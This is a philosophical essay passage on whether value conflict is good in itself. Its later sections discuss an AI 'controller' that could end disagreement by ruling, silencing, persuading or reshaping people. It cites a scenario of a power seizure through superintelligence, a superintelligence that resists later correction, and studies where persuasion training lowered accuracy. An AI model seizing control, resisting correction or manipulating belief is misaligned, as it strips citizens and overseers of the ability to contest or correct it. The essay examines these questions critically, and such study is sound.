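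People who say that nothing can remove conflict also have trouble explaining why anyone should protect it, since something that cannot be lost needs no protection. Hampshire, following Spinoza, says that every group necessarily tries to keep its distinctive character, so diversity is a natural necessity rather than the moral prescription Mill thought it was. Taken strictly, this would make Mill's advice to encourage diversity pointless. But it is only necessary that groups try, and many fail, as when a language dies or a sect loses its last members. A defender of conflict therefore has to name something that can be lost, such as a way of life, a fair hearing or the right to campaign. Mouffe names agonism, but the permanence of antagonism does not show that agonism is worth having.

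### A test with invented figures

A rough calculation with invented figures can help to distinguish people who value contest as a means from people who value it as something more. Suppose a country has passed a law on assisted dying that has a 0.1 probability of being seriously wrong. If it is wrong, it does 100 units of harm. Keeping the law open to contest does 3 units of harm through lost time, money and bad feeling, and catches half of the errors.

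Without contest, the expected harm is 0.1 × 100 = 10 units. Contest prevents half of this, so its net value is 5 − 3 = 2 units. If the country becomes much better at making laws and the probability of error falls to 0.01, the expected harm is only 1 unit, and the net value of contest is 0.5 − 3 = −2.5 units. Contest breaks even when the probability of error is 0.06. Below that, someone who values contest only because it catches errors should want to end it.

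If the probability is 0, contest catches no errors and produces a net loss of 3. Anyone who would still keep it thinks it is more than a way to catch errors. But they might value it for another effect, such as attachment to democratic parties or better judgement. To test whether they value contest for itself, we must also assume that it has no such effects, or that people can get them just as well in another way.

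The theorists would respond differently. Mill would let the dispute lapse, as long as teachers found some substitute for the exercise. Hampshire would insist on a hearing for anyone who still objected, because he thinks refusing one is always unjust, but if nobody objected there would be nothing to hear. Owen would keep the contest going. Mouffe would probably reject the question, since she thinks every settlement leaves somebody out and the probability is therefore never 0. Even if she is right, we still don't know what she would value if it were 0.

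Many people would hesitate to end the contest however low the estimated probability of error, but this may only show that they distrust the estimate. Honig gave a reason for such distrust when she argued that people judge a settlement by standards they learned from it. Suppose officials put the chance of error at 0.01, but there is a one in five chance that they have missed something and the real figure is 0.4. The overall probability of error is then 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.088, and contest is worth 4.4 − 3 = 1.4. Someone who wants to keep the contest for this reason still regards it as a means.

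Those who would keep the contest even if it brought no other benefits may say that citizens who cannot challenge the law are not free, or not equal. In that case they value the contest as part of freedom or equality. To value conflict as an end, they would have to value it even where no such value was at stake. Two castaways might argue for twenty years about whether honour matters more than kindness. If neither enjoys the argument or learns anything from it, and both would be just as free if they agreed, it is hard to see how the disagreement makes their lives better.

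### Contestants who want to win

It is also puzzling to value a conflict that everyone involved is trying to end. A woman who campaigns against assisted dying wants the country to ban it permanently, and if she succeeded completely, the conflict would be over.

Games have the same structure. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Hurka and Tasioulas, in *Games and the Good*, set out the three elements of his full definition:

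- The player has a goal that people can describe without mentioning the game. In golf, it is getting a ball into a hole.
- The rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching the goal. A golfer may not carry the ball to the hole by hand.
- The player accepts the rules because they make the game possible.

A ball in a hole is worth nothing, so the value of golf must lie in playing it. On this account, the struggle can be the only thing of value, even though each player aims to win.

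In *Games*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2020) distinguishes achievement play, in which people play to win, from striving play, in which they take on the aim of winning for the sake of the struggle. When he and his wife used to play racquetball, he tried as hard as he could to beat her. But he says he would have turned down free lessons, because he would have become much better than her and the matches would have stopped being fun. A striving player still has to try to win while the game lasts. Nguyen tells of a ten-year-old who missed this and, while beating his father at Monopoly, kept slipping him money so that the game would not end.

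So there is no contradiction in wanting to win a contest and also being glad that the contest exists.

### Where politics stops resembling a game

Suits's definition already excludes most political campaigns. Hurka and Tasioulas give the example of a farmer who harvests by hand because he cannot afford a machine. He is not playing a game, even though his method is inefficient, because he wishes he had a better one. The campaigner against assisted dying is like the farmer. If all her opponents sincerely changed their minds tonight, she would be delighted and would not miss the campaigning.

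Striving players can also drop their aim when the game is over, without "significant damage" to their lasting values or their sense of who they are, as Nguyen says in a passage that Camp quotes. But a man who supports assisted dying because he watched his mother die in pain cannot drop his aim after the vote. If he turned down a brilliant lawyer to keep the contest close, as Nguyen would have turned down the lessons, he would betray the patients he was campaigning for.

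Nguyen, in *Competition as Cooperation*, argues that games can turn competition into a kind of cooperation, because each player gives the other the struggle they want. But he says this works fully only for people who care about the struggle. Those who mainly want to win remain antagonists, since each is blocking something that matters in the other's life. Consent is not enough either. Nguyen imagines a martial artist who picks out cocky beginners, gets them to agree to a fight and then humiliates them. A good game also needs sensible rules and well-matched opponents. Friends can switch from basketball to darts if they are badly matched, but citizens have to live under the law even if they are badly matched in the argument over it.

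Tennis players also agree about what counts as winning, whereas people in a value conflict disagree about what a good result would be. That disagreement affects whether they have reason to admire each other's efforts. Hurka and Tasioulas argue that difficult activities are good partly because they are difficult. For some readers, who will deny this of an evil aim such as genocide, they offer the weaker claim that difficulty adds value only to good or neutral aims. The aims of a game are neutral, but in the abortion dispute each side thinks the other is trying to do something seriously wrong. On the weaker claim, then, neither side has reason to admire the other's struggle for its difficulty.

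Like a player in a game, a citizen can try to win every vote and still want a system in which she sometimes loses. But she will usually want this because the system is fair or protects her, not because she enjoys the struggle. Hampshire expected critics to accuse him of treating politics as a game, and he replied that the idea of a fair contest is much older than English fair play. This is true, but it does not make the stakes of politics more like those of a game.

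### Ending a dispute and ending contestability

When the campaigner says she wants to win for good, she may mean that she hopes the dispute will end because people stop disagreeing with her. Or she may mean that she wants to end contestability, so that people can't reopen the question even if they still disagree.

If conflict over values were good in itself, the world would have lost something when people stopped defending slavery. Someone might reply that the loss was real but tiny compared with the gain. But people can miss something they were right to give up, such as a family home they sold, and hardly anyone misses the dispute over slavery even in this way.

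Related questions remained open to challenge after that dispute ended. The amendment that abolished slavery in the United States made an exception for the punishment of crime, and campaigners still use the amendment to challenge forced labour in prisons. They can do this without reopening the question of whether one person may own another.

Conflict can also continue without contestability. Under a dictator, people may disagree bitterly about religion for decades while nobody can challenge the law on it. In a free country, everyone might happen to agree about religion but still be able to change the law at the next election. The dictatorship has more conflict over values, but an agonist who cares about equality or freedom should prefer the free country.

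Contestability may still depend on some conflict. If nobody has challenged a law for a century, the right to challenge it may not work in practice, and citizens may not find this out until they need that right. This is a good but instrumental reason to want disputes about some things, and it doesn't give anyone a reason to prolong any particular dispute.

A further question is how much should stay open. Fossen defines agonism as a theory that puts no principle or institution beyond contest. Taken literally, this would mean keeping open whether to bring back slavery, which the descendants of slaves could reasonably see as a threat. Agonists do not usually go so far. Mouffe reserves the category of enemy for people who reject the democratic rules, and Connolly denies that his view means celebrating "any and every identity". An agonist could also let people publish arguments for slavery while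 making its abolition almost impossible to repeal. All these positions accept that openness has drawbacks, and that on some questions they outweigh the benefits of full openness.

### Does praise of conflict excuse domination?

The German philosopher Theodor Adorno was much more suspicious of conflict than the agonists are. He thought modern society keeps itself going through the opposed interests of its members, as workers compete for jobs and firms for customers. In *Negative Dialectics* (1966), he wrote that thinking in contradictions belongs to "the wrong state of things", and that the right state would contain "neither a system nor a contradiction". On this view, people who praise struggle as a permanent part of life mistakenly treat a symptom of injustice as something good for society.

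In *Agon Culture*, Colaguori (2012) adapts Adorno's account of domination to criticize the idea of the agon itself. He argues that competition helps create hierarchies of class, gender and race, and that a culture that celebrates competition makes these hierarchies look natural, because winners can say they won fairly and losers may come to believe them.

An agonist can accept much of this. Two people who apply for the same badly paid job are competing, but neither can challenge the terms that made them rivals. Agonists such as Mouffe and Honig want people to be able to fight over those terms, perhaps by joining a union or voting for a higher minimum wage. So they can use one kind of contest to oppose another. The criticism is still strong against anybody who praises competition without asking who set its terms, and it clearly applies to Nietzsche's early remarks about slavery.

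In *Minima Moralia* (1951), Adorno described a better society as one in which people could be different without fear, which is close to what Connolly wants. But Adorno's view implies that much present conflict would disappear in a just society and that nobody should miss it. Agonists who value conflict as a means of fighting injustice have no reason to disagree, since only someone who valued conflict as an end would have to count its disappearance as a loss.

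### Who pays for the contest

The invented figures include a burden of 3 units from contest but don't show who bears it. Suppose a campaign puts same-sex marriage back on the ballot every few years. Most voters find the debate mildly interesting, but two women who are married to each other have to defend their family to strangers repeatedly and can't be sure they will still be married next year. If they and people like them bear nearly all of the burden, a positive total does not show that the arrangement is fair to them.

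Agonists can reply that weak groups also suffer most when a contest ends too soon. Same-sex couples could not marry until somebody reopened a question that most people thought was settled. Honig expects justice to increase when people have more places to raise a complaint. The best arrangement might therefore make it easy to challenge a law that burdens a minority and hard to challenge one that protects it. Opponents would disagree about which laws do which. In the abortion dispute, for example, each side believes it is defending those who cannot defend themselves.

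This reply works better for some accounts of conflict's value than for others. If contest helps expose injustice, the couple may gain from it over a lifetime even though they suffer from this campaign. If the power to contest is part of political equality, they share in that good with everyone else. But if conflict were an end in itself, the repeated campaigns could be worthwhile even if nobody gained from them. The couple could fairly object that other people were enjoying a good while the two of them bore the harm.

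### Freedom and variety without conflict

Perhaps people who praise conflict value something that usually comes with it, such as variety. Hampshire admired the Greek historian Herodotus for delighting in the variety of human customs, and wrote that the contrast between Athens and Sparta was a glory to both. But Athens and Sparta could have lived just as differently if they had never fought or argued, and most of what delighted Herodotus would still have been there.

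Debates about freedom also raise doubt about whether conflict is good in itself. *Post-Critical Liberalism and Agonistic Freedom* compares a revised liberal idea of autonomy with the agonistic freedom that Michel Foucault and Cornelius Castoriadis described. Both sides want to understand and defend freedom, and "agonistic" describes one kind of it. Someone could value freedom highly and regard conflict as merely what tends to happen when free people have to share one set of laws.

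Conflict over values may be a sign of freedom and difference rather than good in itself. If so, it is like the noise from a school playground. The neighbours might be glad of less of it, but if the playground fell silent at midday, they would be right to wonder what had happened to the children. Similarly, when citizens with very different ways of life stop disagreeing about the law, they may have lost their freedom or their differences, even though the quiet itself does no harm.

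Some goods cannot exist without conflict, and this is the best argument for treating conflict as more than a means. For example, people can show Connolly's agonistic respect only to someone whose deepest convictions they oppose. A Catholic and an atheist who came to share a faith might respect each other just as much, but not in this way. But courage also requires danger, and forgiveness requires a wrong, and people do not conclude that danger and wrongdoing are good in themselves or that we should create more of them so that others can be brave and forgiving. Likewise, although agonistic respect is a good way for people to live with the disagreements they have, it gives them no reason to regret one they have honestly resolved.

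## How an AI controller could end value conflict, and what would be lost

Agonists have little reason to regret a disagreement that people honestly resolve, but an AI controller could end disagreements in other ways. In the dispute over assisted dying, for example, it could:

- rule on the question and enforce the ruling
- take away people's means of opposing the law
- persuade everyone to agree
- shape people so that they no longer differ.

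Different ways of ending a value conflict might produce the same law, such as one that lets doctors help terminally ill adults to die, but citizens would lose different things depending on how the AI controller ended it. Hampshire, Mouffe, Arendt, Honig and Connolly developed their theories with human rulers in mind, so this section infers their views on an AI controller from what they wrote.

### Could anyone have that much power?

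The 2026 essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that liberal democracy depends on a balance of power in which no bad actor can do too much damage. It argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human, would by default end this balance. Solving the alignment problem, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend, would not prevent this, because an aligned system would still make whoever controlled it stronger than everyone else.

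In the essay's scenario, DARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department, builds the first artificial superintelligence (ASI), and the head of the project decides to seize power. The president could order the army to capture the data centres, but the system could defeat the army. Congress could demand control of the system, but the agency could refuse to hand it over. Democracy would then survive only "by the grace of whoever controls ASI".

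The essay allows two exceptions. Power might stay balanced if AI improved slowly, many people controlled it at every stage, and no new generation of systems could overpower all the copies of the previous one. Or the superintelligence might protect democracy and refuse any order to violate people's liberties. To do this reliably, it would have to resist later attempts to change it, so its developers could not correct a mistake. It would still be a controller, because it would have the power to end any argument.

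In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) doubt that such a power will emerge. They point out that no institution in history has had uncontested military and economic dominance, and that elections, the separation of powers and individual rights work to prevent it. They also see no reason why the many groups in a free society would agree to create one. This is a good reply to anyone who expects people to hand over power by treaty, but the head of the DARPA project does not need anyone's agreement. Goldstein and Salib add that AI systems may have goals of their own, so a ruler who depended on them might have to bargain with them. Such bargaining would limit the ruler but give citizens no more say.

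### Ruling on the question

Suppose the controller announces the law on assisted dying and enforces it. A Catholic nurse who thinks the law is wicked may still say so, publish pamphlets and pray outside the clinic, but nothing she or anyone else does will change the law.

If the controller never heard her side, Hampshire would call the procedure unjust, however good the law. Honig would ask about people like a disabled man who fears that his relatives will start to see his life as a burden. Even if his complaint were sound and his neighbours came to agree with him, none of them could reopen the question. Within a generation, doctors and families would have grown used to the law and find his complaint harder to understand. Hampshire describes something similar in a passage from *Innocence and Experience* that Abramovich quotes. He writes of "false fixities", moral claims that a dominant group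 presents as facts of nature to protect its way of life. His examples include the belief that animals have no souls and therefore no feelings that demand respect.

Arendt's verdict would depend on how much the controller decided. If it ruled only on assisted dying, the nurse could still start something new in public, such as a hospice movement that gave dying people better care. But if it ruled on every public question, citizens would be like the Athenians under Peisistratus, who were well governed but confined to their private affairs.

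Mouffe would notice that the two camps no longer treat each other as adversaries, who fight because either side might win. Here neither side can defeat the other, and both can only petition the controller. She would expect the losers to stay angry but lose the legitimate outlet for their anger. Connolly would have the least to complain about, because the Catholic and the atheist would both keep their faiths and could still respect each other. But he would object to anyone placing the law beyond challenge, since it would rest on convictions that many citizens reasonably contest.

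### Taking away the means of opposition

The controller could also close the campaign groups, block their messages and refuse them halls to meet in. A subtler controller might let the nurse write whatever she liked but make sure hardly anyone saw it. She and thousands of others would still disagree, but each might think they were alone.

All five theorists would condemn this, though for different reasons. On Arendt's view, the isolated opponents would lose their power and the assurance that they share a real world with others. Honig would object that the disabled man's complaint would disappear from view, so that even a well-meaning controller might stop looking for it. Connolly's critical responsiveness would be impossible, because people can't listen to a new movement that never reaches them. Neither of Hampshire's two conditions would be met, since nobody would hear the contrary claim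 and no institution would exist in which to make it.

On Mouffe's account, this is the most dangerous of the four methods because it removes agonism but leaves the hostility that agonism had kept in check. Opponents silenced by their governments have often taken up arms. A controller strong enough to stop any revolt would avoid that danger, so the warning that repression leads to violence would give it little reason to hold back. Its critics would need the other reasons against repression, which hold even if no one rebels.

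### Persuading everyone

Now suppose the controller talks patiently with each citizen about assisted dying, for as long as the citizen likes, and answers every question truthfully. After a year, nobody opposes the law.

This is much harder to condemn. Hampshire did not expect it to happen, and he thought the diversity of cultures and loyalties was desirable, but he could not call the result unjust if everyone had received a fair hearing. Honig would want the question to stay open for people not yet born. Connolly would regret the loss of a faith much more than the loss of a dispute, so he would want to know whether Catholics had changed their minds about one law or had stopped being Catholics.

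Arendt would object to the private conversations. When a town reaches agreement in a public meeting, its members speak, answer and surprise one another. If they each reach the same conclusion alone with a machine, they reveal nothing to their neighbours and do not act together. She would consider the agreement itself harmless, but the townspeople would have missed the public life that might have produced it.

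Experiments show that existing AI systems can bring opinions closer together. In 2024, a team led by Michael Henry Tessler of Google DeepMind published a test in *Science* of a system they called the Habermas Machine. People in small groups wrote their opinions on a divisive question. The system drafted statements that it predicted the group would support, the members criticised the leading draft, and the system revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time. Wichers reports in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* that more than 5,700 people took part, that the issues included Brexit, immigration and climate change, and that divisions within the groups narrowed.

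Wichers objects that by counting agreement as success, the designers decided the purpose of democracy before any participant had spoken. The participants did not choose the questions either. The researchers generated them with a language model and removed any that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. Wichers also cites the political scientist Nicolás Palomo Hernández, who points out that Habermas himself accepted disagreement as a legitimate outcome of deliberation. The philosopher Henrik Skaug Sætra worries that people who think the machine's statements are neutral will examine them less carefully.

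These criticisms are fair when applied to the machine as a model for democracy, but weaker when applied to the experiment, in which people could reject a statement and keep their opinions. Tessler's team also cited Mouffe and acknowledged that several views may remain after deliberation. Members of a group can endorse a common statement on immigration because it is well worded and mentions everyone's concerns, but still vote for different laws. The results show that a skilful mediator can bring people closer on a text, and in part on the issue, but not that it can remove a conflict of values.

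*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that AI systems which mediate people's discussions should keep genuine value conflicts visible. It adds that a system can produce varied answers without doing this. For example, a chatbot could defend assisted dying to everyone who supports it and criticise it to everyone who opposes it. Its answers would be balanced overall, but no user would see an argument against their own view.

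Other experiments measured deliberate persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Further training increased the models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A controller trying to get everyone to agree as quickly as possible would therefore have a reason to be less truthful.

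Still, shifting people's average opinion after a conversation is very different from making a whole country agree. The models in these experiments also argued for whichever position the researchers gave them, so rival groups could use the same methods to drive people apart. Persuasion would push everyone in one direction only if a single actor had far more persuasive power than its rivals or could keep them out of the conversation. In the second case, the controller would be silencing its rivals as well as persuading people, and Hampshire would readily call the procedure unjust.

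### Shaping people so that they no longer differ

The controller could end a conflict over values without arguing with anyone. By choosing the stories children hear, the questions their teachers raise and the examples they admire, it could raise a generation that finds assisted dying as ordinary as vaccination, or just as easily one that finds it unthinkable. Either way, nobody in that generation would remember being silenced or losing an argument.

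Hampshire's theory of justice gives surprisingly little guidance here. His first condition protects contrary claims, but in this case there are none to protect. His ban on force does not clearly apply either, since the controller has not threatened anyone. He would have to rely instead on his view of imagination. He writes that people's memories and imaginations attach to particular persons, places, languages and rituals, and that their strongest loyalties grow out of these. To make everyone agree about death, the controller might have to weaken those attachments or give everybody the same ones. Hampshire would see the reduced variety as a loss, but his rules of procedure were never meant to prevent it.

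Honig's theory deals with this case best, because she expects institutions to shape the people who live under them. Her remainders would be the few people whose upbringing did not quite work. A woman who felt an unexplained horror at her father's planned death would have no tradition to help her understand it and no movement to join. Her doctor would probably treat the horror as an illness.

Shaping people to agree would remove a danger that Connolly spent much of his career describing, in which people make themselves feel secure by calling those who differ from them evil. But it would also remove the variety he wanted to protect. Arendt would ask how far the shaping went. People who agreed only about assisted dying could still surprise one another in everything else. If the controller made them predictable in general, they would no longer act in Arendt's sense of starting something new,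 and each birth would bring another person like the rest.

Someone who measures welfare by how far people get what they prefer would find it hard to see any loss. The shaped generation, for example, gets exactly the law it wants, because the controller chose both the law and the generation's preferences. Goldstein and Salib measure welfare this way, and they suggest that a future with permanently fixed values could still be very good if markets and democracy worked well. They admit that fixed values would be more worrying if welfare consists of particular goods, such as friendship or art.

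Nobody has used AI to shape a population in this way, but there is some evidence that AI suggestions make people's writing more alike. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha asked 118 people from India and the United States to write about subjects connected with their culture, some of them with suggestions from an AI model. The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans'. This was a short experiment about style, and people can express very different values in the same style.

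AI advice on voting can also converge for reasons nobody intended. Wichers reports on a working paper in which Sho Miyazaki and Andrew Hall asked five major chatbots to advise simulated voters in Japan's 2026 lower house election. The chatbots consistently recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning views, although more moderate parties held similar positions on the issues tested. The chatbots could read the Communist Party's website and newspaper, but most major Japanese news outlets had blocked them. The paper shows how chatbots from different companies can push people the same way because they rely on the same sources. Because the voters were simulated, it does not show that anyone's vote changed.

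### Agreement that nobody has reached yet

A controller might also act on an agreement that people would reach in the future. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) suggested something like this as a goal for the first superintelligence. He proposed that it should find out what humanity would want if people had more knowledge and quicker minds, had become more like the people they wish to be, and had developed further in one another's company.

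In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knew this would see that in one sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky extends the idea to moral questions, where a better-informed Fred may be very different from the present one. The system would work out what each person would want if better informed, then look for coherence, meaning strong agreement that is not countered by equally strong disagreement. The firm, clear wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60%, so this is not a majority vote. The system would need more agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to warn them away from one, and it should leave options open where people's future choices are unpredictable.

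The proposal might have either of two results for assisted dying. The Catholic and the atheist might still disagree after learning everything relevant. There would then be no coherent wish, and the system should not impose one. Or the system might predict that nearly everybody, including most Catholics, would accept the practice after a century of reflection. It could then permit the practice now, while millions still opposed it.

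The second result troubles agonists because the opponents would lose the argument without it ever taking place. If action is as unpredictable as Arendt thinks, a forecast of what they would say cannot replace their saying it. Hampshire thinks people "hear" both sides in private thought only metaphorically. A system that worked out the nurse's best arguments without meeting her would have heard her only in that sense, and his maxim requires more in public. Honig would ask who decides what counts as growing wiser. Yudkowsky concedes part of this point, admitting that the programmers would still be the ones who decided to hand decisions to humanity.

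Yudkowsky is more cautious than this objection suggests. He says people should respect each other's refusals, so if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He thinks a superintelligence needs different precautions, because granting Fred a fatal wish could be as bad as shooting him. He also meant the proposal as a starting point, from which humanity could choose some other arrangement, or none. In response to the charge that it would create a "tyranny of the extrapolated majority", he asks whether people really want to rule that out entirely, and gives the example of infants, whose own wishes might never lead them to grow into ordinary human beings. The question is fair for infants, but it applies less well to the nurse, an adult who has already given her answer.

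An early criticism, *SIAI CV critique*, points out that the extrapolation might never converge, because any prediction covers a range of possible futures and no single wish may fit them all. It treats this as a possible failure of the proposal, but an agonist would expect this result and rather welcome it, provided the system then left people alone. Yudkowsky wanted the system to fail visibly and safely if humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate.

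### The assumption that reason converges

Some AI researchers argue that much work on alignment assumes rational people would arrive at the same correct values if they had enough time and information and were free from bias and coercion. They compare this assumption to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. A geometry can be consistent with or without the axiom, and people can likewise think about AI safety without expecting values to converge. The researchers treat disagreement as permanent and ask how people can live together despite it. Much like Hampshire, they think courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold societies together even when their members' values remain far apart.

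The criticism applies to anyone who expects AI to discover the one true ethics, a modern version of the Platonic ideal that Berlin rejected. It applies less well to Yudkowsky, who thought it "quite unlikely" that a single unifying moral theory exists and wanted the system to act only where people's wishes agreed. The critics can reply that any working version has to measure agreement, and that its builders will use standards from their own culture. For example, an engineer who regards religious belief as a mistake will expect it to fade as people learn more. If the system predicted that some believers would keep their faith, the engineer would think they had not yet learned enough.

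But rejecting the assumption that values will converge does not protect anyone from a controller. A ruler who was certain that they never would might conclude that someone has to settle the matter by force.

### A controller that hears every side

Suppose, finally, that the controller hears all sides before it rules, as Hampshire asks. On assisted dying, it listens to the nurse, the disabled man, a dying woman who wants help and the doctors who would have to give it. Each says afterwards that the controller understood their case better than any politician had. It then permits the practice with a two-month waiting period, explains its reasons and enforces the ruling.

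Hampshire's first condition is that whoever decides must hear the contrary claims. A controller with unlimited patience might meet it better than any human court. But if the controller knew how it would rule before anyone spoke, the hearing would be a formality. The condition therefore has to require that what people say can still change the ruling.

Hampshire's second condition is that there must be an institution for argument, with rules the parties recognise. In a passage Abramovich quotes from the book version of *Justice Is Conflict*, Hampshire asks for respect for "locally established and familiar rules" and expects catastrophe if that respect breaks down. A new AI controller would have no history of such rules, though it might build one as its rulings accumulated, much as Hampshire hoped governments would slowly build trust through disarmament talks.

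Hampshire also demands that neither he nor his opponents impose a single conception of substantial justice "by domination and by the threat of force". The controller does not break this rule merely by enforcing a ruling that nobody can resist. Every court enforces its rulings, and most people who lose a case could not resist the police. If force were enough to make a ruling domination, no state could ever be just. Hampshire contrasts domination with argument in an institution, and the controller's ruling did come after argument.

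A fair hearing does not determine the outcome, so the controller has to weigh the dying woman's suffering against the disabled man's fear by some standard of its own. A human judge does this too, but other judges will hear other cases, a higher court may disagree, and voters may elect legislators who change the law. The controller would apply its standard to assisted dying, taxes, schools and punishment, and nobody would be in a position to apply a different one. After fifty years, a single conception of justice would govern the whole society, even though every dispute had begun with a fair hearing.

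Abramovich compares Hampshire's procedural justice to a lottery in which rival conceptions of justice are the ticket holders, so no winner may replace the lottery itself. The fair-hearing controller both holds a ticket and runs the lottery. It would even decide complaints about its own rules, such as whether the nurse had enough time to speak. Hampshire wanted people to settle disputes over the rules by hearing both sides too, but the hearing cannot be fair if the controller always judges complaints against itself.

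So Hampshire could accept the ruling on assisted dying and still reject the system that produced it. He was willing to accept a monarch who listens to opposing advisers, which counts somewhat against this conclusion. But monarchs die, quarrel with their nobles and depend on soldiers who may refuse to fight, and these weaknesses give the losing side some hope of a different decision. An AI controller would have none of these weaknesses. If the demand about domination requires anything more than a hearing, it must rule out a judge whom nobody could ever replace.

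The procedural equality that Ceva defends in *'Audi Alteram Partem’ but Why?* leads to a similar result. The controller treats the nurse and the dying woman as each other's equals, but neither is the controller's equal. If it brings its own standard to the dispute, it is arguably also a party to the conflict, and its say outweighs everyone else's combined.

The hearing would also change how citizens treat one another. In a democracy, the nurse has to persuade her neighbours, so she has a reason to find out what they think and why. Under the controller, she would have to persuade only the controller, so she and the dying woman could each prepare an excellent case without ever speaking to the other. Connolly would admire a controller that listened to unfamiliar complaints, but it could not supply the respect he wanted citizens to show each other. Arendt would say that citizens at the hearing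 were speaking to a superior rather than among peers. If the waiting period turned out to be cruel in cases that nobody had foreseen, Honig would want the people it hurt to have some power to reopen the ruling, not just the hope that the controller would hear them again.

### Would the conflict only be repressed?

Mouffe seems to think that nobody can end conflict. In *Agonistic Representative Democracy in Europe*, she says that society is in some sense "always necessarily divided". If she is right, an AI controller that appears to have ended conflict has only hidden it.

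This is plausible when the controller rules or silences people, since the nurse still disagrees and knows it. It is much less so when the controller has persuaded everybody honestly, or has raised a generation that never thought of disagreeing. To call their conflict repressed, Mouffe would have to say that they have a hostility they do not feel, never express and would sincerely deny, and no observation could count against that claim.

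She does not have to make it. She could predict that people who stopped disagreeing about assisted dying would soon divide over something else, as people usually do, but a controller that shaped them thoroughly enough might prevent that. She could also say that antagonism always remains possible, even if it never breaks out again. That may be true, but it would not give anyone a reason to regret the peace.

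Mouffe's theory of hegemony offers a better answer. The controller chose which generation to raise, and so shut out another that could have existed. It succeeded so completely that its power became invisible. On this reading, the conflict is gone, but the choice that removed it remains hidden. Mouffe can criticise the controller for presenting that choice as the natural order, without claiming that anyone is secretly angry.

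In *Democratic Politics and Conflict*, Mouffe argues that whatever makes political identities possible also makes a society without antagonism impossible. This implies only that antagonism will last as long as people have political identities. If an AI controller raised people who never thought of themselves as Catholics, workers or feminists in any way that mattered to politics, antagonism could end without contradicting her argument. The loss would be the "we" that people form when they take a side.

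In Electra, Mouffe distinguishes theorists who see the political as a space of liberty and common action, such as Arendt, from those who, like her, see it as a site of conflict and antagonism. She thinks the first group fails to face how deep division goes. But that group has an advantage here, because Arendt can say that the generation shaped by the AI controller has lost its freedom whether or not any antagonism survives. Mouffe first has to explain what is missing from a society where nobody is anyone's enemy.

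### The case for ending conflict

The Thirty Years' War, which began partly as a struggle between Catholics and Protestants, killed several million people in central Europe, and many states have since imprisoned, expelled or murdered people for their beliefs. A controller that ended conflicts over values would save far more lives than any improvement in public debate could. One of Yudkowsky's aims was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over what the first superintelligence should do.

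Hampshire's own priorities seem to support letting the controller intervene. He wrote that people should avert massacre, starvation and torture at all costs, "or almost all costs". He also allowed exceptions to fair procedure in emergencies, and thought humanity was unlikely to survive for long without reasonably fair ways to settle international disputes. If two nuclear powers were about to go to war over a holy city and only a controller could stop them, it would be strange to forbid the controller from intervening because it had not yet heard both sides.

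But an exception for emergencies does not justify abolishing the procedure. On Abramovich's preferred reading, fair procedure itself protects against great evils. The cases for and against the controller therefore both rest on preventing the same evils, and the question is which arrangement makes them less likely. Hampshire's list includes tyranny and humiliation alongside massacre and starvation, so a controller that ended every war by becoming a tyrant would replace some of the evils on the list with another.

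An AI controller would also have to keep judging well. Goldstein and Salib defend democracy partly because voters can notice that things are going badly and remove the people in charge without knowing which policy is best. They think this will matter more in the far future, when uncertainty about policy may be greater and long-lived rulers could entrench their mistakes. If a controller misunderstood what dying people need, those people might notice at once and still be unable to do anything about it. Fewer people might die in wars, but anyone the controller harmed would be protected only by its willingness to change.

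The horrors of war are a reason to end violence, but an AI controller could do that without ending value conflict. It could disarm two nuclear powers that both claim a holy city and let their citizens keep arguing about it indefinitely. In Mouffe's terms, this would end the fighting between enemies and leave room for adversaries. To justify ending the dispute too, the controller's defenders would have to show that the argument was bound to turn violent again despite the controller's power to prevent violence. That is hard to believe if the controller can enforce any ruling it likes.

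A family hiding from a religious militia would probably welcome peace imposed by an AI controller, even if it silenced every preacher in the country, and none of the five theories gives a good reason to tell them they are wrong. The nurse and the dying woman are in a different position, because people in most democracies argue bitterly about assisted dying without killing one another. Ending that argument would therefore prevent very little bloodshed.

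## Could an AI controller keep the contest open?

An AI controller that can enforce any ruling could still let the nurse, the disabled man and the dying woman argue over assisted dying, and step in only if somebody picked up a weapon. Their contest would then last only as long as the controller allowed it. Whether agonists would still value it depends on what a real contest requires.

Agonists have been slow to say what institutions would keep the contest open. Lowndes and Paxton report that the political theorist Ed Wingenbach found Mouffe's and Connolly's ideas about institutions "frustratingly shallow". He also saw that agonists might hesitate because every institution limits contest in some way. A parliament, for example, has to decide who may sit in it and when a debate ends. Wingenbach proposes to keep much of Rawls's liberalism, including its institutions, but to drop the hope of consensus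 and treat the framework as a product of history that people may change. Lowndes and Paxton think this relies too much on Rawls, and they look for ways to make institutions easier to contest.

Manon Westphal has worked out the most detailed proposals. Möllhoff (2020), in *Die Normativität agonaler Politik*, a review of Westphal's book of the same name, notes that Westphal does not read agonists as praising conflict. She reads them as offering standards for how to conduct it. Taken together, these writers suggest four conditions for a real contest, and Nietzsche adds a fifth:

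- The contestants offer real alternatives. Mouffe compared the French presidential candidates Jacques Chirac and Lionel Jospin to Coca-Cola and Pepsi, because she saw so little difference between them.
- The result takes effect, and the losers have a chance to reverse it later. In the budgeting process that the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre pioneered, residents rank spending priorities and their decision is binding. Westphal, in *Assessing the Agonistic Potentials of Citizens’ Assemblies*, complains that governments usually "cherry-pick" from what such assemblies recommend.
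- The opposition has protection. Westphal would give groups with little influence better bargaining positions, for instance through a right of veto.
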